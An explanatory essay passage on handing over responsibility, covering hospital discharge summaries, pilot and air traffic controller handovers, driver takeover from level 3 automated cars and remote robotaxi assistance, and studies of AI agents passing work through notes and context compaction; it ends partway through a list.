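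Discharge summaries also often omit pending tests when patients move to another institution. *Pending Laboratory Tests and the Hospital Discharge Summary* covered 564 patients with strokes, hip fractures or cancer who went on to sub-acute care, such as rehabilitation. Of the 181 who had laboratory tests pending, 20 had a summary that recorded them.

These studies measure what doctors knew and wrote down, not how many patients were harmed. A result that one doctor missed may have reached another. Patient Safety Solutions' *Tests Pending at Discharge* (2011) describes a 2011 review that came closer to measuring harm by counting results that nobody followed up. The share ranged from 20 to 60 per cent for inpatients and from 1 to 75 per cent for emergency patients. These ranges are too wide to be much use for estimating the rate at a typical hospital.

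The harm can be serious. AHRQ PSNet's *Treatment Challenges After Discharge* describes a man whose urine culture showed that his infection was resistant to a standard antibiotic. The result arrived two days after he went home. A nurse noticed it when his family brought him back, by which time he was confused and had severe sepsis.

Better summaries would help, but a doctor named in one may not have read it or agreed to anything. It would be safer for the hospital doctor to stay responsible for checking a result until a named colleague agrees to take over.

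### Making the transfer an explicit act

Aviation has a clear procedure for transferring responsibility. In a plane with two sets of controls, both pilots may try to fly at once, or each may think the other is flying. American flight instructors therefore teach a three-step exchange. The pilot giving up the controls says "You have the flight controls." The other pilot takes hold and replies "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats "You have the flight controls" and lets go.

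The pilot handing over the controls keeps flying until the other pilot has accepted them, so there is no gap in control, and the final confirmation guards against both pilots flying at once. The exchange settles only who is flying, so a pilot can accept the controls correctly without knowing that the fuel is low.

An air traffic controller has to understand the traffic before taking over, so the procedure is longer. The rulebook of the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), divides it into four stages:

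1. **Preview.** The incoming controller reads the status displays, watches the traffic, listens to the radio and says when they are ready for the briefing.
2. **Briefing.** The outgoing controller explains the traffic and anything unusual, and answers questions.
3. **Transfer.** The incoming controller states that they have taken responsibility. The outgoing controller releases the position and notes the time.
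4. **Review.** The outgoing controller stays to check for omissions and see whether the new controller needs help, then signs them on from the time noted.

The two controllers are equally responsible for the briefing. The sender must make it complete, and the receiver must make sure that it happens and be fully satisfied with it. SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* similarly advises controllers to accept responsibility only once they are completely satisfied that they understand the situation, which in effect gives the receiver a right to refuse the transfer. Only one controller is in charge of the traffic during the review, although both are watching it.

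Flight 2574 happened to disappear from radar during one of these briefings. Two controllers were handing over to a third when all three noticed that the aircraft's signal had gone. The controller who had taken over was clearly responsible for dealing with the problem. He called the flight four times and told his supervisor, but it was too late to save anyone.

A signature can also mark the moment of acceptance and record who accepted. It shows who is responsible more reliably than it ensures that anyone has checked what they are signing for, as Piper Alpha's permits showed. The inspector who signed for the new boot in Houston had not examined how it was fitted.

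Signatures work better if the incoming worker signs after the outgoing worker's final entry. The night inspector in Houston read the turnover sheet before his colleague had made that entry, and a requirement to sign beneath it would have prevented this. The entry was short, but the plural "boots" might have led him to ask about the left side.

### The first minutes after taking over

Air traffic controllers appear to make more mistakes soon after they take over a position, as we would expect if handovers are risky. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, studied 1,965 cases between 2001 and 2004 in which American controllers let aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. More of these errors happened in the first ten minutes on position than in any later ten-minute period, a pattern that had lasted two decades.

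However, every controller who takes a position works the first few minutes, and far fewer are still there an hour later. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, allowed for this with sign-on records from six American control centres in 2006. The last column of the table divides the errors by the number of controllers still on position:

| Minutes on position | Errors | Controllers still on position | Errors per 100,000 |
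|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 30–40 | 36 | 1,035,214 | 3.5 |
| 40–50 | 25 | 874,583 | 2.9 |
| 50–60 | 24 | 681,312 | 3.5 |
| 60–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 |

The early peak in errors almost disappears when the rates are not rounded. Bailey suggested that 14 of the 52 errors in the first ten minutes, or 27 per cent, might be connected with the transfer, but he based this on the difference between the first two rates after rounding them to 0.004 and 0.003 per cent. The difference between the unrounded rates amounts to four or five errors, which could easily be chance.

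A flat rate does not prove that handoffs are harmless. Controllers usually relieve one another when traffic is light, so the first few minutes after a handoff should be safer than average. If they are only as safe as the rest, the handoff may be adding some risk that the light traffic offsets.

On the accident forms, investigators marked the briefing as a cause in 455 of the 1,965 errors, but Bailey and colleagues could find details for only 37. They also heard that investigators often recorded any breach of procedure, whether or not it had contributed to the error. Among the errors with details, nine in the first ten minutes involved an incoming controller who had not used information from the briefing, and five involved an incomplete briefing.

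There is hardly any direct evidence that relief procedures prevent errors. Bailey and colleagues found no documented evaluations of earlier attempts to reduce errors, many of which had concentrated on the briefing. The FAA has kept refining the procedure anyway, and since July 2026 its *Air Traffic Control* (2026) has told controllers to keep the checklist displayed throughout the briefing. The case for stating the moment of transfer rests mainly on how it works, since it takes a few seconds and removes a specific doubt about who is in charge.

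The overlap may be too short to do much good. Outgoing controllers generally watch their replacements for less than 30 seconds. In 11 of the 24 errors that Bailey and colleagues could document most fully, the incoming controller had failed to use something from the briefing. Seven of those errors came between one and eight minutes after the transfer, by which time the outgoing controller would normally have left. With a ten-minute overlap, the outgoing controller might have caught them, but every change would then take ten minutes of a second controller's time, and most changes go well without it.

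## Taking over from automation at short notice

A driver who takes over from an automated car may be reading when the alarm sounds and has only seconds to start driving, whereas an air traffic controller who relieves a colleague can study the screen first and ask questions.

The problem is greatest at level 3 on engineers' scale for driving automation. At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Level 3 lets the driver look away, provided they take back control on request. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without the driver's help. Under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, only systems at level 3 or above may let the driver disengage from driving.

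### From the request to steady control

A takeover starts with a takeover request, usually a warning sound and a symbol on a display. The driver looks up, puts their hands and feet back on the controls, and then steers, brakes or switches the automation off. They also have to work out how fast the car is going, what is around it and what the automation cannot handle. The takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. The time budget runs from the request to when the automation can no longer handle the situation.

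Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed these steps with 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some were playing Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. After the request, 90 per cent of the players had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet back on the controls within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched the automation off within 7 to 8 seconds. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for the same share to glance at a mirror and the speedometer. Some were therefore driving for several seconds before they had checked their speed or looked behind them.

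Drivers look up and grab the wheel soon after an alarm because these movements hardly depend on the traffic. Cao, Zhou and colleagues call this the orientation stage in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. In this stage, drivers act intuitively before they are fully aware of the situation. Deciding whether to change lanes takes longer because the driver has to find the other cars and judge how fast they are approaching.

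Automation accounts for only part of the delay. Kuehn and colleagues gave the same warnings to people who had been driving manually, who also needed time to check their surroundings. The distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer than the manual drivers, but they braked for hazards just as promptly and drove a little more slowly afterwards, so they may have made up for what they didn't know by being careful.

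Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, observed 37 drivers in a simulator for a minute after the automation switched off. In one drive it switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. So even if a car runs straight just after a takeover, its driver may barely be steering yet.

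Drivers kept their eyes on the road more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals, which they could anticipate. When it switched off because they were looking away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. The comparison is hard to interpret because, by design, drivers in the second case were inattentive when the automation switched off. Drivers may have done better after the regular switch-offs because they expected them, or because they were already paying more attention.

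### Findings from 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could have reacted.

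To see what makes a difference, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
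| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The last row is based on five studies or fewer. The effect of a handheld device may also be smaller than the row suggests, because it was only about half a second in a statistical model that held the other conditions constant. Some added delay is still plausible, since a driver has to put a phone down before taking the wheel. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), which combined 42 papers, also found longer delays from tasks that occupied the eyes, mind and hands than from tasks that occupied only the eyes and mind.

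A short takeover time is a doubtful goal. People who have more time use more of it, to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Zhang and colleagues measured only time, not the quality of the driving that followed, and they cite studies in which short time budgets led to fast but hazardous braking or steering.

The average probably also understates how long an ordinary driver would take. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and practice makes people much faster. Someone who buys a level 3 car might go weeks without a takeover request. Experiments also tend to leave out people who never respond, since they have no takeover time to average. In DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, participants took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel, but four people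 never tried to take over.

Studies also differ in when they stop timing a takeover. Cao and colleagues found that some counted manual driving as starting once the steering wheel had turned a quarter of a degree, while others required ten degrees. A driver who nudged the wheel while reaching for it could therefore count as being in control in some studies but not in others.

The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average driver. Across 397 results, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, which measures how much drivers' times vary. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to widen the differences between drivers too, and the slowest may be much slower. The studies are too small to show how often a driver would be asleep.

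Drivers' takeover times vary even more when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people either read a newspaper or monitor the automation, and let them take over at their own pace. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Takeover times were longer and varied more when drivers were reading. Someone who took 25 seconds may have been able to act much sooner, but a planned takeover, such as one before a motorway exit, could easily allow that much time.

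### A worked example at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds and about 361 metres in ten seconds.

To estimate how many drivers would miss a given time budget, we need to know how much takeover times vary between individual drivers. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report describes differences between group averages, so it is unsuitable for this estimate. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, list more suitable figures from an experiment in which drivers were reading and the takeover was not urgent. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds, and older drivers took 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

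Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. For a mean m and a standard deviation s, its two parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

For the younger drivers, σ is 0.469 and μ is 1.174. The share who need longer than a budget of B seconds is

1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This gives the following estimates:

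| Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h | Younger drivers who miss it | Older drivers who miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 181 m | 18% | 29% |
| 7 seconds | 253 m | 5% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 361 m | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 15 seconds | 542 m | 0.05% | 0.06% |

The shares of drivers who miss short time budgets are probably too high, since drivers hurry when they have to. The shares for long budgets depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. With an ordinary bell curve, about one younger driver in 5,600 would take longer than ten seconds, instead of one in 125. Both curves have the same mean and standard deviation, so a designer cannot work out from those two numbers how many very slow drivers to expect.

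A driver who acts before the time budget runs out may still be too late. Suppose the budget ends when the car would hit a stationary lorry. Even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs just over 80 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.3 seconds without braking. With a seven-second budget, the driver therefore has to start braking within 4.7 seconds, and the share of younger drivers who are too late rises from 5 to 21 per cent.

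### How much warning is enough

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for taking over control. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments with distracted drivers, although one of the first studies to use it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. The right budget can also depend on speed. In one study, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but about right between 100 and 130 km/h.

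Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a safety margin, which they call the takeover buffer. They subtracted typical takeover times from the recommended time budgets and got an average buffer of six seconds. That average depends on which budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the 11 studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so a larger buffer might have worked better.

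Liang and colleagues also suggest that a warning can come too early. Outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then gradually decline, because drivers who see nothing wrong may become impatient or take the request for a false alarm. The evidence for the decline is weaker than for the improvement. They expect safety to stay high beyond the best point and most of the loss to be in comfort and efficiency, and they cite a study in which elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

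Takeover times are also hard to predict. Sensors can detect whether the driver's hands are free and where the driver is looking, but they reveal much less about what the driver has understood. In 1,143 real-world takeovers reported by four manufacturers, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds, which is faster than in simulators. These were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how someone reading a newspaper would respond.

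A car can give a long warning only if it detects the problem early. It can use its map to anticipate the end of a motorway, but not a mattress that has just fallen off a van. When a problem is this sudden, the automation has to deal with the immediate danger itself.

### When automation hides the problem

Automation can compensate for a growing fault so well that nobody notices until the fault is severe. The person then has to take over without warning and without having seen the problem develop.

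This happened on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. The NTSB's 1986 accident report describes the sequence. At 41,000 feet, the outer engine on the right wing lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the nose right and tended to roll the plane the same way. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel left, and it had to turn the wheel further as the plane slowed.

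The crew concentrated on the engine and the falling speed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, he also removed the correction that had been keeping the plane's right side from dropping. The plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Some signs were visible, since the control wheel was turned well to the left and the instruments showed the plane's attitude. But no warning alerted the captain to how much the autopilot was correcting or what would happen when it stopped. He knew about the engine, but the plane he took over was in a much worse state than its level flight suggested.

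Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, had described this danger two years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for its effects, so the trend isn't visible until it is beyond control. She therefore wanted automation to monitor unusual changes and to fail obviously. In a car, for example, the system could alert the driver that it has been steering steadily to the right to hold a straight line, which might be the first sign of a soft tyre.

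Bainbridge also argued more broadly that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which includes the situations too difficult or unusual to automate. The operator then has to step in at the hardest moments, with less practice and without the understanding that comes from doing the job continuously. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. The driver of a level 3 car has no comparable time to prepare before taking over.

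### Four ways to design the takeover

A longer warning is the simplest improvement, and Zhang and colleagues favour it over new kinds of alarm. They recommend better sensors and communication between vehicles so that a car can detect trouble further ahead. The extra time helps slow drivers without making fast ones rush, but sensors will always detect some problems too late for a long warning.

Monitoring the driver can prevent some hopeless takeovers, because the car can wake a dozing driver before handing over control. But in one of Merat's drives, the automation switched off when drivers looked away, which returned control to them when they were least ready. By the third switch-off, about half of the drivers had learned to keep the automation on by watching the road. Watching the road is useful at level 2, but having to do it removes much of the reason for buying a level 3 car.

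If the driver does not respond, the car can stop by itself. In Kuehn's simulator it did so after ten seconds, and some drivers needed it to. An automatic stop protects drivers who are asleep or ill and would not respond to any reasonable warning. But stopping in a motorway lane risks a collision from behind, and the automation may misjudge which manoeuvre is safe. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

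The most ambitious option is to have no human fallback. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles of this kind. Nobody in the car has to take over in a hurry, so takeover time no longer matters. But the automation has to handle everything it meets in its permitted area, or at least stop safely, and automation that can do this is much harder to build and validate. It still seems the sounder choice where a person would otherwise have to take over within a few seconds, even if the car can then operate in fewer places.

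### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. It requires a warning and driver monitoring. According to a copy of the text on MarkLines, the system must also handle all situations while it is on, including failures, and be able to stop the car safely if the driver does not respond.

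The original version of UN R157 limited the system to 60 km/h in a single lane, which made it mainly a traffic jam assistant, according to *ALKS*, a page by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it in June 2022, along with new provisions on stopping safely and collecting data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

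The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. If the driver does not take over, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though it may start at once after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

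The system also has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, from signs such as eye movements and use of the controls. When it issues a transition demand, it must switch off any film or game on the car's own displays. This does not stop the driver from using a handheld phone, the distraction with the clearest effect in Zhang's analysis.

Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to get their hands back on the wheel, but Kuehn's distracted drivers needed 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and speedometer, and steering in Merat's experiment took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. This gap matters more at the higher speed limit. In ten seconds a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and stopping in a lane is much more dangerous in fast traffic than in a jam.

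### Few level 3 cars on sale

Level 3 automation has spread slowly. Honda leased 100 cars with a level 3 traffic jam system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, later offered it in California and Nevada, and eventually raised the German version's maximum speed to 95 km/h. BMW introduced a system for the 7 Series in Germany in 2024 that worked at up to 60 km/h.

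The European market for level 3 cars then shrank. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it launched in January 2026, reportedly because of low demand and high costs. In December 2025 China had approved its first two level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Fleet companies linked to the manufacturers were to run them, so the approvals did not put the cars on general sale.

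Regulation is therefore well ahead of what buyers can get. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes Britain's own procedure for deciding which cars count as self-driving. A car maker still has to persuade people to pay for a system that works only on certain roads and may interrupt them at any time. Takeover research is relevant to this commercial problem as well as to safety, because a driver who must be ready within ten seconds cannot sleep and may not get much work done.

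### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, but they still refer some problems to people. When a Waymo car encounters a situation its software cannot interpret, it can send a question and its camera views to a remote assistant. The assistant might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around a parked lorry. The software continues to steer, brake and detect obstacles while the assistant makes that judgement.

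Assisting an automated car remotely is easier in one way than a level 3 takeover, because the car can usually slow down or wait for the answer. The assistant doesn't have to take the wheel at 36 metres a second. But they start without knowing what happened in the last few minutes, and they see the street only through cameras. They may also have to answer a narrow question without seeing why it matters.

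In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote assistant gave it an incorrect instruction, the journalist Brad Templeton reported in Forbes. A moped rider braked to avoid the car and fell. The software was still responsible for avoiding collisions, but the assistant's instruction overrode its handling of the red light. A second check against the car's own reading of the signal might have caught the error.

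An automated car can also block traffic while it waits for a person to answer. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

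A remote team can be small if cars need help at different times. But a power cut or a flood affects hundreds of cars at once, and a team sized for a normal day is then far too small. Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the number of handoffs rather than making each one faster.

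### Blame after a late takeover

Suppose a car issues a takeover request, the driver brakes six seconds later, and the car hits a stationary van two seconds after that. The driver was in control at impact but may have had no realistic chance to understand the situation, and the automation was driving when the danger arose.

Liang and colleagues set out how the driver and the manufacturer might argue. The driver could say that the manufacturer chose too short a time budget. If the budget was generous, the manufacturer could say that the driver ignored the request, and the driver could reply that they had learned from constant early warnings not to worry. Liang and colleagues expect such disputes to depend on the car's data recorder. A log can show when the request sounded and when the driver touched the wheel, but not when the driver understood what was happening.

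Investigators have often focused on the last person to take over. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Flight 006 accident was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. This was partly fair, since the instruments were in front of him, but it emphasized his attention rather than an autopilot that could reach its limit without a clear warning. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over.

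The law can protect drivers by fixing in advance when responsibility returns to them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and this immunity continues through a transition period after a request to take over. When that period ends, they have a driver's responsibilities again, whether or not they have worked out what is around them. If a regulator sets the length of the period by how quickly people grab the wheel, some drivers will be legally responsible for traffic they have not yet seen.

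## Passing work from one AI agent to the next

When one AI agent takes over from another, the sender has usually stopped running, so the receiver cannot ask what a line in the note means. It has only the note, the files and whatever else the system's designers decided to provide. A model is in much the same position after compaction partway through its own task.

### What the human evidence predicts

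If AI agents behave like people, they should lose the most information when it is retold repeatedly. When nurses handed over 12 invented patients by speech alone, all the information was lost after three handoffs. At Sellafield, descriptions of a tank made it sound more harmless over several shifts. Written records should help, especially if they reach the recipient unchanged, as the printed sheets did. Half-finished work should be the hardest to pass on, because the sender may not yet know what matters.

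The comparison with people is imperfect. A model can read a long log in seconds and doesn't get tired, so it may make better use of a written record than a nurse at the end of a night shift. But a new agent starts with no memory of the job, unlike a nurse who comes back to the same ward the next evening.

### Worlds with hidden rules

An incomplete note on a real task is hard to interpret because the writer may have known the missing fact and left it out, or may never have known it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu separates these cases with 56 small text-based worlds. The rules of each world form a short list of facts, so Liu can check a note against them.

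One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. The agent gets no explanation of this on the screen and has to work it out from what happens.

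An agent plays one "life" at a time. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. The agent earns 0 to 5 marks for its progress in that life. Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and each life uses a different version from the one before. An agent therefore benefits greatly from knowing the rules, but not from copying the previous agent's moves.

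The designer of each world also wrote a note of at most 300 characters stating all of that world's rules. A fairly weak model reached the goal in 0.6 per cent of lives without this note and in 95.8 per cent with it, so 300 characters are enough to convey the rules in a form the model can act on.

### Separating the causes of the loss

Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row:

- **Memory.** One agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.
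- **Record relay.** Eight agents play one life each. Each receives the full record of the earlier lives, meaning every screen and action but not the earlier agents' reasoning.
- **Compaction relay.** Eight agents play one life each, and each receives a note of up to 300 characters. The agent that writes the note can read the full record of every life so far.
- **Relay.** Eight agents play one life each from notes of the same length, but the writer has seen only the note it inherited and its own life.

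Each arrangement differs from the next in one respect, which makes it possible to split the handoff loss. Let M, F, C and R be the average scores in lives five to eight under memory, record relay, compaction relay and relay. Then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from changing the agent, since both agents have the full record. F − C is the loss from compressing that record to 300 characters once. C − R is the loss from compressing repeatedly, with each note based on the last one instead of on the record. When the three parts are added, the middle terms cancel and leave M − R, as in Xie and colleagues' formula, but here a part can be negative. For example, M − F can be negative because a fresh agent might do better than one that has played every life.

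### How much did not pass

All six models learned less in the relay than when one agent kept its history. In the table, "learning lost" is the gap between the two as a share of the single agent's gain over an agent with no information. The last column shows how many lives the single agent took to reach the chain's eighth-life score.

| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Learning lost | Eight generations equal |
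|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 lives |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 lives |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 lives |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 lives |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 lives |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 lives |

For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent did in four lives. The chains progressed more slowly but were still improving in the eighth life.

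The relay lowered gpt-6.1-sol's score more in worlds that took longer to understand. The drop was 0.03 marks in worlds the model could solve alone within two lives, 0.62 in those it solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 in those it solved later or never. When one life is enough to work out the rules, the note only has to state them. This pattern fits the prediction that half-finished work is the hardest to hand over.

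Stronger models will probably lose less information when handing over today's tasks, but still have the same problem with harder ones. The weaker models lost little in the hardest worlds because they learned little there to pass on, and they lost more in worlds that the stronger models found easy.

### Summaries written from summaries

To find out which part of the handoff was to blame, Liu ran all four arrangements for three models, each on the ten worlds where it had lost the most. The table gives the parts of the loss in marks:

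| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent did not clearly hurt performance. For gpt-6-astra, fresh agents with the full record did slightly better than the agent that had played every life, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero. Repeated compression did the most damage to the two strongest models. Writing each note from the full record recovered 82 per cent of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol, without making the notes longer. For gpt-5.6-terra it recovered only 40 per cent, perhaps because a weaker model is also worse at summarising a long record.

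These percentages may be slightly too high. If the ten worst worlds were chosen using the same runs that supplied the relay scores, some of those scores will have been low by bad luck, making any other arrangement look better by comparison. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol lost, or 61 per cent.

The content of the relay notes helps to explain why the chains fell behind. The share of facts that gpt-6.1-sol's notes had right rose from 30 per cent after the first life to 50 per cent by the fifth, and then levelled off. A correct fact survived into the next note 89 per cent of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 per cent of the time. Ignoring wrong statements, gains and losses balance when

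0.11p = 0.14(1 − p)

where p is the share of facts that are right. This gives p = 0.56, close to the observed level. Liu describes the chains as good at carrying conclusions and poor at reaching them. That seems right, but losing one correct fact in nine at every handoff was also enough to cancel much of what each new agent discovered.

Many working systems build each summary on the last one. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the resulting decay "summarization drift". OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

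The damage is not inevitable, however. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper's results or rebuilding a program from its documentation, and varied how full the context could get before compaction. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, compared with about twice or less at the highest. Yet the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token context windows, barely changed. The score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research paper tasks at the lowest setting.

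These agents' results probably differ from Liu's because their progress was saved on disk. An agent that has forgotten how far it got can open the program and look, much as the waterworks operator could walk over to the pumps. In Liu's worlds, only the note survived from one life to the next. The coding result is less precise than it sounds, because it rests on three papers and two programs, with two runs for each setting. Agents also still tend to lose what they cannot recover from their files, such as a rule about what they must not do.

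Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where it was. This did not help the two models with large windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell further, to about 0.24. The result can be reconciled with Liu's finding that the record is valuable, because Liu's writers had the record in front of them when they wrote, whereas Salle's agents saw it only if they opened the file. When a summary doesn't show that something is missing, the agent has little reason to look for it, just as the night shift on Piper Alpha had little reason to search for a second permit.

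### Plans that look like facts

A summary can also add things that were never in the record. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied agents that operate simulated apps, such as email and text messaging. With its full history, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1 per cent of the tasks in an average of 12.1 steps. With a standard kind of compaction, it solved 76.8 per cent and needed 18.6 steps, so the summaries increased the number of steps proportionally more than they reduced the success rate.

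Min and Chen then checked 26,881 entries from such summaries against what the apps had returned. Of the entries for exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, 3.4 per cent had no source there or in the previous summary, compared with 67.7 per cent of open to-do items. The summariser had made up the unsourced to-do items, and the agent that read them could not distinguish them from what the apps had reported.

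In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that 29 went wrong when the agent carried out a particular summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the apps' output and three contradicted it.

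The figure for to-do items overstates how bad the summaries were. Min and Chen did not count the user's request as a source, because the agent could still see it, so a to-do item that only restated the request counted as unsupported. An unsupported plan may also be a good one. Even so, deleting the unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved on all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across four tests.

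Most of these invented plans did not come from drift. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary contained about four of them. A writer working from the full record can therefore still introduce them. A simple precaution would be to separate the agent's observations from its suggested next steps, so that it is clear which lines the receiver may overrule.

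### Why better instructions did not help

The obvious remedy for a poor note is to ask for a better one. Liu tried this with gpt-6.1-sol on its ten worst worlds, where notes written in response to a plain request led to a score of 1.65:

- Asking the writer to revise the inherited note instead of starting a new one gave 1.98.
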